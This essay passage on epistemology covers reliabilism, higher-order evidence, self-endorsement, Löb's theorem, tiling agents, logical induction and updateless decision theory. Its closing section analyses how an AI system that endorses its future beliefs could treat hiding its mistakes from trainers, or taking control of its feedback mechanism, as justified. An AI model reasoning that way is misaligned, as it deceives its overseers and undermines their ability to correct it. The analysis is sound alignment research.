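| Follow her mood | 0.4 on 100 days, 0.2 on 100 | 30 of each 100 | 0.22 |

The credences her moods produce average 0.3, so they passed the weak test of matching her expected future credence to her present one. They fail the reliability test, because it rains on 30 per cent of the days when she says 0.4 and on 30 per cent of the days when she says 0.2. She would be slightly more accurate if she didn't update at all. Calibration is only part of the accuracy she wants from a method, since forecasting the yearly average every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help her tell rainy days from dry ones.

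Using reliability as a test of legitimacy requires three assumptions, all of which philosophers have challenged. The test assumes that there is a fact about which process produced an update, that a reliable process is enough to make the update legitimate, and that an unreliable process is enough to make it illegitimate.

### How broadly to describe the process

Reliability is a tendency, so only a repeatable kind of process can have it, but every episode of forming a belief belongs to many kinds. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe Smith, who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree nearby. She formed the belief by sight, and by relying on the shape of a leaf. She also identified a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window pane, and identifying trees behind solid obstructions is usually unreliable.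 These kinds differ widely in reliability, and until the reliabilist picks one, reliabilism has no consequences for Smith's belief.

Conee and Feldman require the choice of description to follow a general rule. Otherwise the reliabilist could first decide whether a belief is justified and then pick a description that gives that answer. Everyday categories are too broad for such a rule. A hasty glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about how many leaves it has. Habits have the same problem, because someone who always judges the theme of a philosophy article by its last paragraph will sometimes be justified and sometimes not. Scientific categories leave too many candidates, since one episode of seeing is an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and a visual process.

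The problem affects one of Goldman's own examples. A surgeon operating on a man's brain puts it into a certain state, and the man suddenly believes, for no reason, that his brain is in that state. Goldman counts this belief as unjustified even if, by a law of nature, nobody can have it without being in the state. The process never produces a false belief if it is described as believing that one is in a state because one is in it, but it would presumably do so nearly always if it is described as acquiring a belief through a surgeon's interference. Goldman needs the second description to count the belief as unjustified, but his criterion doesn't specify which description to use.

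Defenders have made some progress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Jack Lyons proposes describing a process by the psychological algorithms that produced the belief and the factors that affect how well they run, such as lighting and attention. That rules out irrelevant details like the colour of Smith's socks. Others rely on how people ordinarily classify these processes. Martin Jönsson showed people film clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how the characters had come to believe them. The answers converged, and the more reliable people judged a character's method to be, the more justified they judged the belief. This is good evidence that people use something like Goldman's criterion, but weaker evidence that they classify processes correctly.

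For most updates, how we describe the process won't matter much, because any sensible description leads to the same verdict. Indoctrination is harder because a cult recruit believes what his teachers tell him, and so does a student at an honest school. Goldman, with some hesitation, counted only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process, and by that standard the recruit and the student may be using the same process. Sanford Goldberg revises this view, arguing that whether a belief based on someone's word is justified depends partly on how reliably the speaker formed it. If he is right, the cult's methods count against the recruit's belief even if the recruit's own trust works exactly like the student's.

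### A clairvoyant with no reason to trust his gift

In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined a man named Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. This belief is justified by Goldman's criterion, but BonJour thought it was plainly unjustified. If Norman believes he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to, and if he doesn't, he can't explain where his belief about the President came from.

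According to one reply, people carry mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs. Clairvoyance resembles things on the bad list, so they reject Norman's belief even when a philosopher assures them that his power works. This may explain why people judge Norman as they do, but it explains only that. Lyons instead adds the condition that a belief that doesn't rest on inference must come from a system that developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints, as eyesight does. He suspects that readers imagine Norman got his power from radioactive waste or a neurosurgeon's prank. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) argues that several of the reliabilists' replies fail and that Norman's belief is undermined by a special kind of doubt about how he came to have it.

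Requiring agents to have evidence that a process is reliable before they use it would be too strict. Young children have no views about where their beliefs come from, and Goldman is surely right that they can still have justified beliefs. Norman, however, is an adult who knows that beliefs which arrive from nowhere are usually worthless, and this may count against him. A child who had grown up with clairvoyance and constantly checked it against what she later saw would be in a much better position than Norman, even if she could not explain it.

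### The deceived twin

The opposite case is someone who reasons well and is always wrong. Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer first raised this case as a problem for reliabilism in 1983, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem*. In the version in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026), a demon feeds Renée experiences that seem ordinary, such as picking up her coffee cup, when there is no cup. Suppose she has an ordinary twin who has the same experiences and draws the same conclusions from them. Renée's perception is completely unreliable, yet it seems strange to say that her twin's beliefs are justified and hers are not.

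Some reliabilists accept that conclusion and say that Renée is only blameless, like a driver who breaks the speed limit because of a faulty speedometer. Beddor doubts this is enough. When it seems to Renée that she is sipping coffee, she shouldn't believe that she isn't, and it isn't clear that she should suspend judgement, so it seems she should believe that she is.

Another reply is to judge Renée's perception by how well it works in our world, where it is reliable. Goldman considered the same move for a benevolent demon who makes people's wishes come true. If we judge by our world, wishful thinking remains a bad method even where it always succeeds. But as Beddor points out, Renée's demon could use the same rule to judge us by his world and declare our perceptual beliefs unjustified. A more promising version is to judge a faculty by how well it works in the conditions in which it can fulfil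 its function. Renée's perception then counts as reliable if her eyes evolved to track objects and a demon later abducted her. But the reply fails if her ancestors had always lived under the demon, because her eyes would never have had that function.

 

Renée handles her experiences as well as anyone could, but they come from someone who is deceiving her. Her beliefs can therefore be reasonable even though the way she acquired them is unacceptable. Similarly, jurors who carefully weigh perjured testimony deserve no criticism, even though the liar has corrupted their verdict. A test of reliability detects the corruption but not the jurors' good conduct, so reliability can't be the only thing we assess.

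### Learning that one's own reasoning is impaired

Goldman himself raised a further difficulty with the case of Jones, who has accurate memories of being seven. His parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia and later invented these memories. If Jones ignores this and goes on believing his memories, a reliable process still sustains his beliefs, but they no longer seem justified. Goldman therefore added the condition that the agent must not have had another reliable process available that would have led him to drop the belief. Jones fails this condition because he could have taken his parents' word into account.

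What his parents told him is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well one is thinking. Christensen, in *Formulating Independence*, examines it through the case of Alicia. A reliable source tells her that exactly one of Karla and Kayla was born in May, and that either Kayla was or the twins Layla and Lola both were. She correctly reasons that if Karla was born in May, so was Layla, and becomes 0.99 confident of it. Then she learns that someone slipped her a drug that distorts this kind of reasoning. When she took it in the past, she felt clear-headed, but 30 per cent of her confident answers to problems like this one were wrong. She lowers her credence to about 0.7.

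Alicia could try to avoid this by going through the argument again. The premises are true, the conclusion follows, and she believes the conclusion, so the drug can't have affected her this time. But this uses the reasoning in doubt to clear itself. Christensen therefore requires her to assess her reliability independently of that reasoning. She should treat herself as a measuring instrument and ask how likely the conclusion is, given that someone in her condition has reached it. Writing H for the conclusion and c for her initial credence, the rule in its simplest form is

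$$\text{new credence in } H = P_{\text{ind}}(H \mid \text{she reached credence } c \text{ in } H, \text{ and what she knows about her reliability})$$

where the subscript means that she sets aside the direct support her evidence gives to H.

Some invented numbers show how the rule works. Suppose Alicia thinks there is a 0.5 chance that she took the drug, and that when sober she is right 99 per cent of the time when she is this confident. Assuming the drug makes her no more or less likely to become so confident, her new credence should be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.845. If she were certain she had taken a stronger drug that made such answers wrong 90 per cent of the time, her credence should drop to 0.1. The correction can also go upwards. Christensen imagines a hiker who thinks rain is 0.5 likely and learns that she tends to be too optimistic about the weather. If it had rained on 65 of the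 last 100 days when she gave rain a 0.5 chance, she should use that record to calibrate herself and move to 0.65.

An agent who sets aside the support that evidence gives a conclusion can still use the evidence in other ways. If two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers, each should normally become less confident. But if one knows that the other is bad at sums with sevens, he may take into account that the bill contains three sevens, because that fact doesn't depend on his own calculation. The rule can also treat two conclusions from the same evidence differently. Christensen describes a doctor who uses a blood test to rule out one disease by simple reasoning and another by complicated statistics. If she learns that she has taken a drug that affects only complicated statistical thinking, she should remain confident that her patient doesn't have the first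 disease but become less confident about ruling out the second.

Following the rule makes Alicia's credences incoherent. She is still confident of both premises, which together entail the conclusion, so the rules of probability require her to be at least as confident of the conclusion as she is that both premises are true. Her credence of 0.7 in the conclusion is too low to meet that requirement. Christensen, in *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, accepts that an agent in her position has to break one rational requirement or another. He thinks lowering her credence is clearly the better choice, though still an imperfect one. Conditionalization can't reproduce the change, since it would never lower her credence in the conclusion below her credence that both premises are true. If Alicia's change is legitimate, then some legitimate changes leave an agent less coherent than before.

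### Whether a correct argument keeps its force

Several philosophers deny that Alicia should lower her confidence in her conclusion at all. Her premises entail it whether or not she has taken the drug, and a sober friend who knew everything she knows, including that she had taken it, could be certain of the conclusion. They see no reason why the same evidence should support the conclusion less when Alicia is the one who has it.

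Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argued in 2014 that no theory of justified belief can satisfactorily include such retreats. Suppose one rule requires Alicia to believe what her premises entail, and another requires her to hold back when she has evidence that she is impaired. If she has such evidence, the rules conflict. Ranking them only postpones the problem, because she could also get evidence that she has misapplied the ranking. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be justified even when the agent has strong evidence that it isn't.

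Michael Titelbaum reached a similar view in 2015 from a premise that many of his opponents share, that it is irrational to hold a belief while also thinking that rationality forbids it. For example, a detective might correctly conclude from the evidence that Lucy is the thief, then hear from his partner that he usually misreads evidence late at night. He can't rationally remain convinced of Lucy's guilt while thinking that his evidence doesn't support it. Most people would tell him to give up his belief that Lucy is guilty. Titelbaum argues that rationality never permits a mistaken view of what rationality requires, so a thinker who has responded correctly to the evidence should keep the conclusion. Brian Weatherson's *Normative Externalism* (2019) defends the broader claim that what matters is following the correct principles, not the principles one accepts.

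The defenders of correct reasoning are right that the argument itself has not changed. But suppose 100 people in Alicia's position all feel clear-headed and are 0.99 confident, and 30 of them are wrong. If they all stay at 0.99, their average score, by the measure used for the commuter, is about 0.29. If they all drop to 0.7, it improves to 0.21. The defenders can reply that it would be best for the 70 who are right to stay at 0.99 and only the other 30 to change. That is true, but none of the 100 can tell which group she is in, so if they were told to stay at 0.99 if they are right, all of them would stay.

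The reliability criterion alone doesn't settle which side is right. Alicia's reasoning was valid, and valid reasoning never leads from truth to falsehood, but she was also reasoning under the influence of the drug, and such reasoning fails 30 per cent of the time. This is again the problem of how to describe the process. Christensen's answer has the advantage of using the description Alicia could act on.

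### Beliefs with an accidental cause

Evidence of impairment can also come from something as ordinary as where a person studied. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for his graduate work. At Oxford he came to accept a sharp distinction between statements that are true because of what they mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements whose truth depends on how the world is. Harvard students of the time, influenced by W. V. Quine, mostly rejected the distinction. Cohen thought he would probably have rejected it too had he gone there, and this disturbed him because where he studied has no bearing on whether the distinction is sound.

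The fact that someone would have believed otherwise in different circumstances isn't enough reason for them to doubt their belief. Suppose a student takes a statistics course only because a timetable clash kept her out of pottery, and she learns that a run of heads doesn't make tails more likely. Had she taken pottery, she would still think it does. She holds her new belief because of an accident, but knowing this gives her no reason to doubt it, since the accident put her in a position to learn.

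Roger White argued in a 2010 paper that learning what caused a belief does little by itself to undermine it. When such a discovery does undermine a belief, it does so by revealing something else, such as that the method was unreliable or that equally well-informed people disagree. Cohen's case fits this well. He should be bothered that clever people at Harvard examined much the same arguments and reached the opposite conclusion, which he could have learned without thinking about his choice of university.

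Katia Vavova (2018) gives a more definite rule, that an agent should revise a belief to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. Suppose Cohen sets aside the arguments for and against the distinction and finds that the two departments' students are equally able and well taught. He might then be no more than, say, 50% confident that the Oxford view is correct. If he knew instead that one department punished students for disagreeing with their supervisors, he would have an independent reason to trust the other.

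Under Vavova's rule, revising a belief requires a reason to think one is wrong, and lacking a reason to think one is right is not enough. This matters for very basic beliefs. If someone worries that her upbringing or evolution gave her all her moral beliefs, and sets them all aside, she has nothing left with which to judge whether they are mistaken. Christensen makes a similar point about arguing with a conspiracy theorist who rejects most of what one believes. Once everything in dispute is set aside, one has little reason to think the conspiracy theorist is reliable, and so little reason to give way. He finds it plausible that people are entitled to some trust in their own thinking by default.

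The recruit cannot claim the same protection if he knows that other cults have used the same methods to convince their members of incompatible doctrines. At most one of those cults can be right, so the methods must usually fail. He can work that out without assuming anything about his own cult's teachings, so he has an independent reason to think they are false.

### One false belief in exchange for many true ones

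If accuracy is what makes a way of updating good, it seems that a pill could be legitimate if it instilled one false belief and made many others true. Hilary Greaves (2013), in *Epistemic Decision Theory*, constructs a case where the trade can be calculated exactly. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and their decisions to come out depend on her credence q that the first child is there. Each will come out with a chance of

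$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}q$$

If Emily believes her eyes, q is 1 and each of the ten has a 0.5 chance of coming out. Her best credence about each is then 0.5, which gives an expected squared error of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is instead certain that there is no child in front of her, her squared error about that child is 1. But all ten will then come out, and she can be certain of that, so her total is only 1. Disbelieving her eyes would make her more accurate overall, yet it seems plainly irrational. Greaves examined versions of the theory on which agents choose credences for their expected accuracy, and found that none could match intuitive judgements in all such cases.

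Selim Berker (2013) makes the same objection with a more familiar kind of bribe. An atheist scientist can get a research grant only from a religious organisation that funds only believers. She is too bad a liar to fake belief, so she would have to really believe in God. The grant would let her replace many false beliefs about important matters with true ones, but the prospect of getting it is no reason to think that God exists.

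Goldman's criterion appears to handle these cases, because it judges each belief by the process that produced it, not by what the belief leads to. A pill that made Emily disbelieve in the child would do so whether or not a child was there. Her beliefs about the other ten could still be legitimate, since she would base them on her knowledge of how the children decide.

But reliability is an average over many beliefs, so Berker argues that it still allows the same kind of trade. He imagines a man who judges every whole number he considers not to be prime. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, so he would be right about 92 per cent of the time in that range, and the figure rises towards 100 as the range grows because primes become rarer. His method is highly reliable, so reliabilism counts his belief that 17 isn't prime as justified, even though he never checks whether anything divides 17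 and his success with other numbers has no bearing on it. A reliabilist could describe the method more narrowly, as judging small numbers this way, but would need a rule for doing so that wasn't designed to get the right answer about 17.

A gain in overall accuracy therefore doesn't make a change of belief legitimate, although it can be a reason to make the change. If the research mattered enough, the scientist might sensibly take a pill that made her believe in God, accepting the belief as a side effect. She would then have the same problem as Alicia. While she remembered the pill, she would know that it would have given her the belief whether or not God exists, so to keep the belief rationally she would also have to forget how she got it.

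## Whether an agent can endorse its own way of updating

The scientist who takes the pill has to forget taking it because she could not approve of forming beliefs that way. Her case suggests another way to test an update, by asking whether an agent who knows how she updates can approve of it by her own standards. She can always apply this test, even though she often can't check how reliable her methods are.

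### Methods that recommend themselves

In 1971 the philosopher David Lewis pointed out that an inductive method, a rule for making predictions from observations, can also be used to estimate how accurate inductive methods are, including itself. He called a method immodest if it rates itself at least as highly as any rival, and he thought it unreasonable to adopt any other kind. He compared a method that rates a rival above itself to a consumer magazine that nobody could trust completely because it recommends a different consumer magazine as the best buy.

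Lewis applied the idea to a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had described. If it has rained on r of the last n days, these methods set the credence in rain tomorrow at

$$\frac{r + \lambda/2}{n + \lambda}$$

where λ is a number that controls how slowly the method moves away from 0.5. After 8 wet days out of 10, the method with λ = 2 gives 9/12 = 0.75, and the method with λ = 0 gives 0.8. Lewis argued that, under certain assumptions, exactly one of these methods is immodest, which seemed to settle which of them to use. But sometimes the winner was the method with λ = 0, and anyone using it would be certain after a single wet day that the next day would be wet too. Lewis thought it would be unreasonable to adopt that method, so he suspected his assumptions, including his measure of accuracy.

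Whether the commuter expects to gain by changing her credence without new evidence depends on the measure. Suppose we score her by the plain distance between her credence in rain and the outcome, again counting rain as 1, so that lower scores are better. With a credence of 0.3, she expects a score of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 if she stays at 0.3, and 0.3 if she moves to 0. She would therefore expect to gain by becoming certain of a dry day, although she has learned nothing. If we use the squared distance instead, she expects 0.21 if she stays and still 0.3 if she moves to 0, so she stays. Philosophers call a measure strictly proper if an agent always expects her own credence to score better than any other.

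Hilary Greaves and David Wallace used measures of this kind in 2006 to prove that an agent expects conditionalization to be her most accurate policy. Suppose she will learn exactly one of several possible pieces of evidence, and she decides in advance which credence q_E in a proposition A to adopt after each piece E. Write p_E for her present credence in A given E. With squared distance as the measure, her expected score is

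$$\sum_E P_0(E)\,\big[\,p_E(1-q_E)^2 + (1-p_E)\,q_E^2\,\big] \;=\; \sum_E P_0(E)\,\big[\,p_E(1-p_E) + (q_E-p_E)^2\,\big]$$

Only the last term depends on her choice, and it is zero when q_E equals p_E, which is what conditionalization requires. For example, the commuter expects a forecast to move her credence to 0.9 or 0.1. Her expected score is 0.09 if she plans to conditionalize, 0.10 if she plans to overreact and become certain either way, and 0.21 if she plans to ignore the forecast.

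This result is valuable because it shows that an agent with coherent credences has no accuracy-based reason to want a different rule. But she calculates these scores using her own credences, so the figure of 0.09 is correct only if the forecasts are as good as she thinks they are.

### Why self-approval is too easy

Someone whose predictions nearly always fail can approve of his methods in the same way. Brian Skyrms's textbook *Choice and Chance* (1966) discusses people who expect past patterns to reverse. After a dry week, such a person predicts rain, and after a wet week he predicts sun. If we tell him that his predictions have nearly always failed, he replies that a rule with such a poor record is bound to succeed next time. He approves of his rule by applying it to its own record. The usual defence of ordinary induction, that it has worked so far and will therefore go on working, has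 the same form.

Greaves and Wallace's theorem doesn't rule him out either. Suppose he is 0.9 confident that each day's weather will differ from the day before, and that he conditionalizes. He expects an average score of 0.09 and correctly calculates that, by his own credences, no other policy would do better. If the weather in fact stays the same on 80 per cent of days, his average score is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.65. He would have scored 0.25 by saying 0.5 every day. He could learn from his failures if he had begun with some doubt about his theory of the weather, but the theorem does not require that.

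Jonathan Vogel gave an everyday example in 2000. Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge but has never checked whether it works. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full. She then compares the reading with that belief and concludes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and hardly anyone thinks Roxanne can learn that the gauge is reliable this way. Yet reliabilism seems to allow it. If the gauge works, Roxanne forms her beliefs about the tank by a reliable process. Her eyesight is reliable when she reads the dial, and generalising from many cases is normally reliable too.

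Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory on which people can learn from a source before they know it is reliable. On such a theory, someone could confirm that her colour vision works by looking at a few cards and noting that each one was the colour it looked. But if she had to know that her senses were reliable before she could learn anything from them, it is hard to see how she could begin, because any check on her senses would have to use them.

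Suppose Roxanne starts out 0.8 confident that the gauge works. She was certain to find agreement every time, whether the gauge works or is stuck on "full", so the agreement is no evidence either way and her credence should stay at 0.8. If she had instead compared the gauge with a dipstick ten times, and a faulty gauge would have matched the dipstick only half the time, ten matches should raise her credence above 0.999.

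An agent's approval of her own methods is informative only if she might have withheld it. Lewis was right that she has a problem if she withholds it, since she would then be relying on a method she thinks is inferior. She avoids that problem if she approves, but the man who expects the weather to reverse avoids it too, because he also approves of his own method.

### Löb's theorem and agents that rely on proof

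Agents that accept only what they can prove find it very hard to endorse their own way of updating. Some AI researchers have wanted such agents because a machine that rewrites its own code could make an irreversible mistake, and a proof seems the best protection against one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) gives the example of the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. The machine may rewrite any part of its own program, but only after a built-in search has found a proof in favour of the rewrite.

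In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied whether such an agent could approve of a successor like itself. They described "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that the most straightforward design fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

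Let T be a proof system strong enough to prove things about its own proofs, and φ any statement. Löb's theorem is that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ. The proof uses an odd but legitimate sentence, S, which is equivalent to "if T proves S, then φ". Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", and call this the trust assumption.

1. If T proves S, then T also proves that it proves S, because checking a proof is something T can do.
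2. In that case T can combine S with the fact that it proves S, and derive φ.
3. T can follow the reasoning in the first two steps, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves φ".
4. By adding the trust assumption, T proves "if T proves S, then φ".
5. That is equivalent to S. So T has proved S, and it can prove that it has done so.
6. From the last two steps, T derives φ.

The argument works for any φ, including 0 = 1. If T could prove the trust assumption for every statement, it would prove every statement. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

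Suppose a machine runs a power station and acts only when it can prove in T that the action is safe. It considers handing control to a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The first machine can prove that the second will open a valve only if T proves that opening the valve is safe. But it also has to get from "T proves that this is safe" to "this is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can prove that step only if it can already prove that opening the valve is safe. It would therefore have to work out all the second machine's safety proofs in advance, which would leave little reason to build the second machine.

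The first machine could approve a successor with a weaker proof system, since a strong system can sometimes prove that a weaker one makes no mistakes. But that successor would need an even weaker successor, and each generation could prove less than the one before.

The problem concerns an agent's trust in itself as well as in its successors. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent that is considering changes to its own code can't even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it already uses. The paper also reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive strength. So the theorem rules out the obvious design but not every design. The paper itself proposes adding a notion of what is assertible,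 distinct from what is true, so that a system can affirm its own reasoning in that sense.

The problem also arises for agents other than machines that prove theorems. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on standard logics of knowledge and belief, several of which become inconsistent once agents can consider sentences like S. These logics imply that an agent believes, for every proposition, that if she believes it, it is true. By Löb's argument, she would then have to believe every proposition. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this.

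People trust themselves without waiting for a proof, and so do most AI systems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observed that AI's recent successes had come from statistical learning, not logic. But the obstacle still matters to anyone who wants a guarantee. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists it among the formal obstacles to AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, and settles for systems that can trust their successors approximately and for a limited time.

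### Trusting the results of further thought

Löb's argument depends on certainty. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent might trust itself by being confident, though never certain, that its conclusions are right. Such an agent still has to handle sentences about itself, such as "my credence in this sentence is below 0.5". If it knows its exact credence, it can see that the sentence is true when that credence is below 0.5 and false otherwise, so any credence leads to a contradiction. In the same year Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that an agent can avoid this if it knows its own credences to any precision short of perfect. Its credence can then be 0.5, and it can't tell whether the true figure is slightly above or below.

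*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) extended self-trust to beliefs that change through thinking. Suppose a mathematician has a credence of 0.1 that a distant digit of π is 7. If she computes the digit, her credence will go to 0 or 1, although she will have observed nothing new about the world. Conditionalization cannot account for this change, because the digit follows from the rules of arithmetic and the laws of probability would require her to be certain of it already.

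The paper's solution is an algorithm called a logical inductor, which treats credences as prices in a market. Each day it prices a growing list of mathematical statements, and a ticket for a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The imaginary traders in this market are reasonably fast computer programs that look for mistakes in the prices. The algorithm sets prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

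Self-trust follows from the absence of such traders. If the price of some kind of statement were regularly 0.1 today when a quick calculation would show that it was going to be 0.3 next month, a trader could keep buying at the lower price and selling at the higher one. Since no trader can do this for ever, the inductor's present credences must come to match the credences it expects to have later. Roughly, its self-trust property is

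$$P_{\text{now}}(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A) > p) \;\gtrsim\; p$$

If the inductor supposes that further thought will make it more than 0.7 confident of A, it should be at least about 0.7 confident of A now. This is close to Dorst's Trust principle, which also uses thresholds but concerns the credences that evidence supports rather than those a particular algorithm will reach.

The property would fail if the inductor could suppose exact facts about its later credences. Consider the sentence "next month my credence in this sentence will be below 0.5". If the inductor supposes that next month's credence will be 0.5 or higher, the sentence is false, so its present credence on that supposition should be 0, far below 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that logical inductors do not satisfy the exact version, and that it would not be desirable if they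 did. The theorem therefore blurs the threshold, so that a later credence just above 0.5 hardly counts as above it.

This self-trust is better founded than Roxanne's, because it results from the inductor's resistance to traders that would exploit any pattern it missed. But the guarantee holds only in the long run. A logical inductor can make a finite number of mistakes of any size, and its early credences can be almost anything. The theorem also assumes that the same algorithm will produce the later credences. If someone tampers with the program overnight, the next day's credences are no longer those of a logical inductor.

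### Agents with no wish to modify themselves

An agent might endorse its way of updating and still want to change how it makes decisions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies this for agents that maximise expected utility and don't need proofs. In the paper, an earlier stage of an agent trusts a later stage if it would not prefer to modify the later stage, given the opportunity. Some of an agent's properties tile if its earlier stages trust its later ones even when the available modifications would remove those properties.

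An agent that updates in the ordinary way doesn't always tile, meaning that it wouldn't always choose to keep its current way of making decisions. Suppose Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 had the coin landed heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that updates on the result will refuse. Before the toss, it would therefore like to turn itself into an agent that pays. This doesn't conflict with Greaves and Wallace's theorem, which is about the accuracy of beliefs. The agent's belief that the coin landed heads is accurate, and it wants to change how it acts on that belief.

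Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this conflict by having the agent take the action it would have wanted to commit itself to in advance. In Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, the agent uses its initial credences to choose a whole policy at once, meaning a complete list of what to do in each situation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that the world is fair. By fairness they mean that the utility of a policy depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Write eff(π) for a policy that produces the same outward behaviour as π without any self-modification. Then the assumption is

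$$\text{if } \mathrm{eff}(\pi_1) = \mathrm{eff}(\pi_2), \text{ then } E(u \mid \pi_1) = E(u \mid \pi_2)$$

For the proof, suppose a robot could rewire itself with a soldering iron so that it would later pay Omega. It could instead pretend to use the iron and then pay anyway. An observer would see the same behaviour in both cases, so by the fairness assumption the second policy is just as good, and the robot has no reason to prefer rewiring itself. Some assumption like fairness is necessary because if agents were rewarded for rewriting themselves, any agent would have a reason to do it.

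Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its choices in a single calculation, so no stage of it has to trust another. They want a theorem that respects what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, which says that an agent may be unable to predict what a later or cleverer agent will do and so has to trust it because of its general properties. The power station's first machine was in this position.

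Their second theorem is about Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, in which the agent chooses one action at a time while uncertain about its other choices. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first choice in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 0.9 chance that it presses red on the other occasion, the expected payoff is $4.50 for red and only $1 for green, so it presses red. It would be better off modifying itself into an agent that always presses green.

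The theorem therefore needs a second assumption, policy coordination. Write π* for the agent's actual policy and o for a situation it might face. Then

$$\text{if } E(u \mid \pi) \ge E(u \mid \pi^*), \text{ then for every } o,\;\; E(u \mid \text{do } \pi(o) \text{ in } o) \ge E(u \mid \text{do } \pi^*(o) \text{ in } o)$$

Coordination requires that if another policy is at least as good overall, each of its actions must also look at least as good when the agent considers that action alone. The button case violates this assumption, because pressing green twice is the better policy but a single green press looks worse than a red one. Given both fairness and coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Fairness guarantees an equally good policy without self-modification, and coordination then requires the action that policy recommends to look at least as good as the self-modifying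 one.

Demski and colleagues complain that the agent trusts itself almost entirely because of the coordination assumption, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". Nothing about how the agent makes decisions justifies that trust.

Their third theorem comes closer to what they want. The agent knows that all its choices come from the UDT 1.0 rule, but doesn't need to know which actions the rule will select. With some further assumptions about fairness and coordination, they again prove that it never strictly prefers to modify itself. But the proof covers only self-modifications that change the agent's response to just one other situation and don't bring about any further self-modification. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choice at least as highly as if it already knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues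 compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. A fourth theorem, in an appendix, reaches the same conclusion by assuming that knowing one of the agent's actions would never change which action is best elsewhere.

They call all these results sketches and would like to rebuild them on logical induction, which can handle an agent's uncertainty about its own computations. This is difficult because UDT relies on the agent's initial credences, which are nearly arbitrary in a logical inductor.

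Even a complete theorem of this kind would show only that an agent is stable, because the proofs don't require its credences to be accurate or its values to be good. The man who expects the weather to reverse could satisfy all their assumptions, and so could an agent with cruel values. Stability is desirable in an agent that already has good standards, but it makes bad standards harder to correct.

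### Endorsement as an estimate of legitimacy

In *Legitimate Deliberation*, Demski separates the attitude that the tiling results describe from what makes the attitude correct. He defines endorsement with a formula that can apply to two people or to two stages of one agent. Write P_1 for Alice's credences and P_2 for Bob's. Alice endorses Bob's opinion about x if, for any range from a to b,

$$P_1(x \mid P_2(x) \in [a,b]) \in [a,b]$$

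For example, if Alice learned that Bob's credence in rain was between 0.7 and 0.8, hers would move into that range. She might endorse Bob about the weather but not about wine. If Bob is Alice at a later time, the formula becomes a version of the reflection principle.

Alice knows from experience that she can endorse the wrong people, so her endorsement is only an estimate of legitimacy. Demski compares the distinction between endorsement and legitimacy to the one between utility and goodness. Any agent has a utility function, whatever it values, and any agent endorses some ways of reasoning, whether or not they are good. This is why Demski warns against building an AI system to produce whatever people would endorse most. Such a system would probably find and exploit some flaw in how people decide whom to trust.

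The distinction matters in practice for an AI system that keeps learning from human feedback. Suppose the system endorses all its future beliefs, including those that its trainers will give it. If it predicts that on Wednesday its trainers will judge that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it will shut down on Tuesday. One advantage is that people's corrections could take effect before they noticed the problem.

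But the system might also be able to influence the feedback. Suppose, for example, that it is considering hiding its mistakes and is only 0.1 confident that this would be right. It predicts that if it hides them, its trainers will see a perfect record and reward it, and this training will raise its confidence that hiding them was right to 0.95. Since it endorses all its future beliefs, it should already be 0.95 confident, conditional on hiding its mistakes, that doing so is right. The approval it would gain by deceiving its trainers would therefore count as evidence that deceiving them is right. Taking control of the feedback mechanism would be an even more effective way to get that approval.

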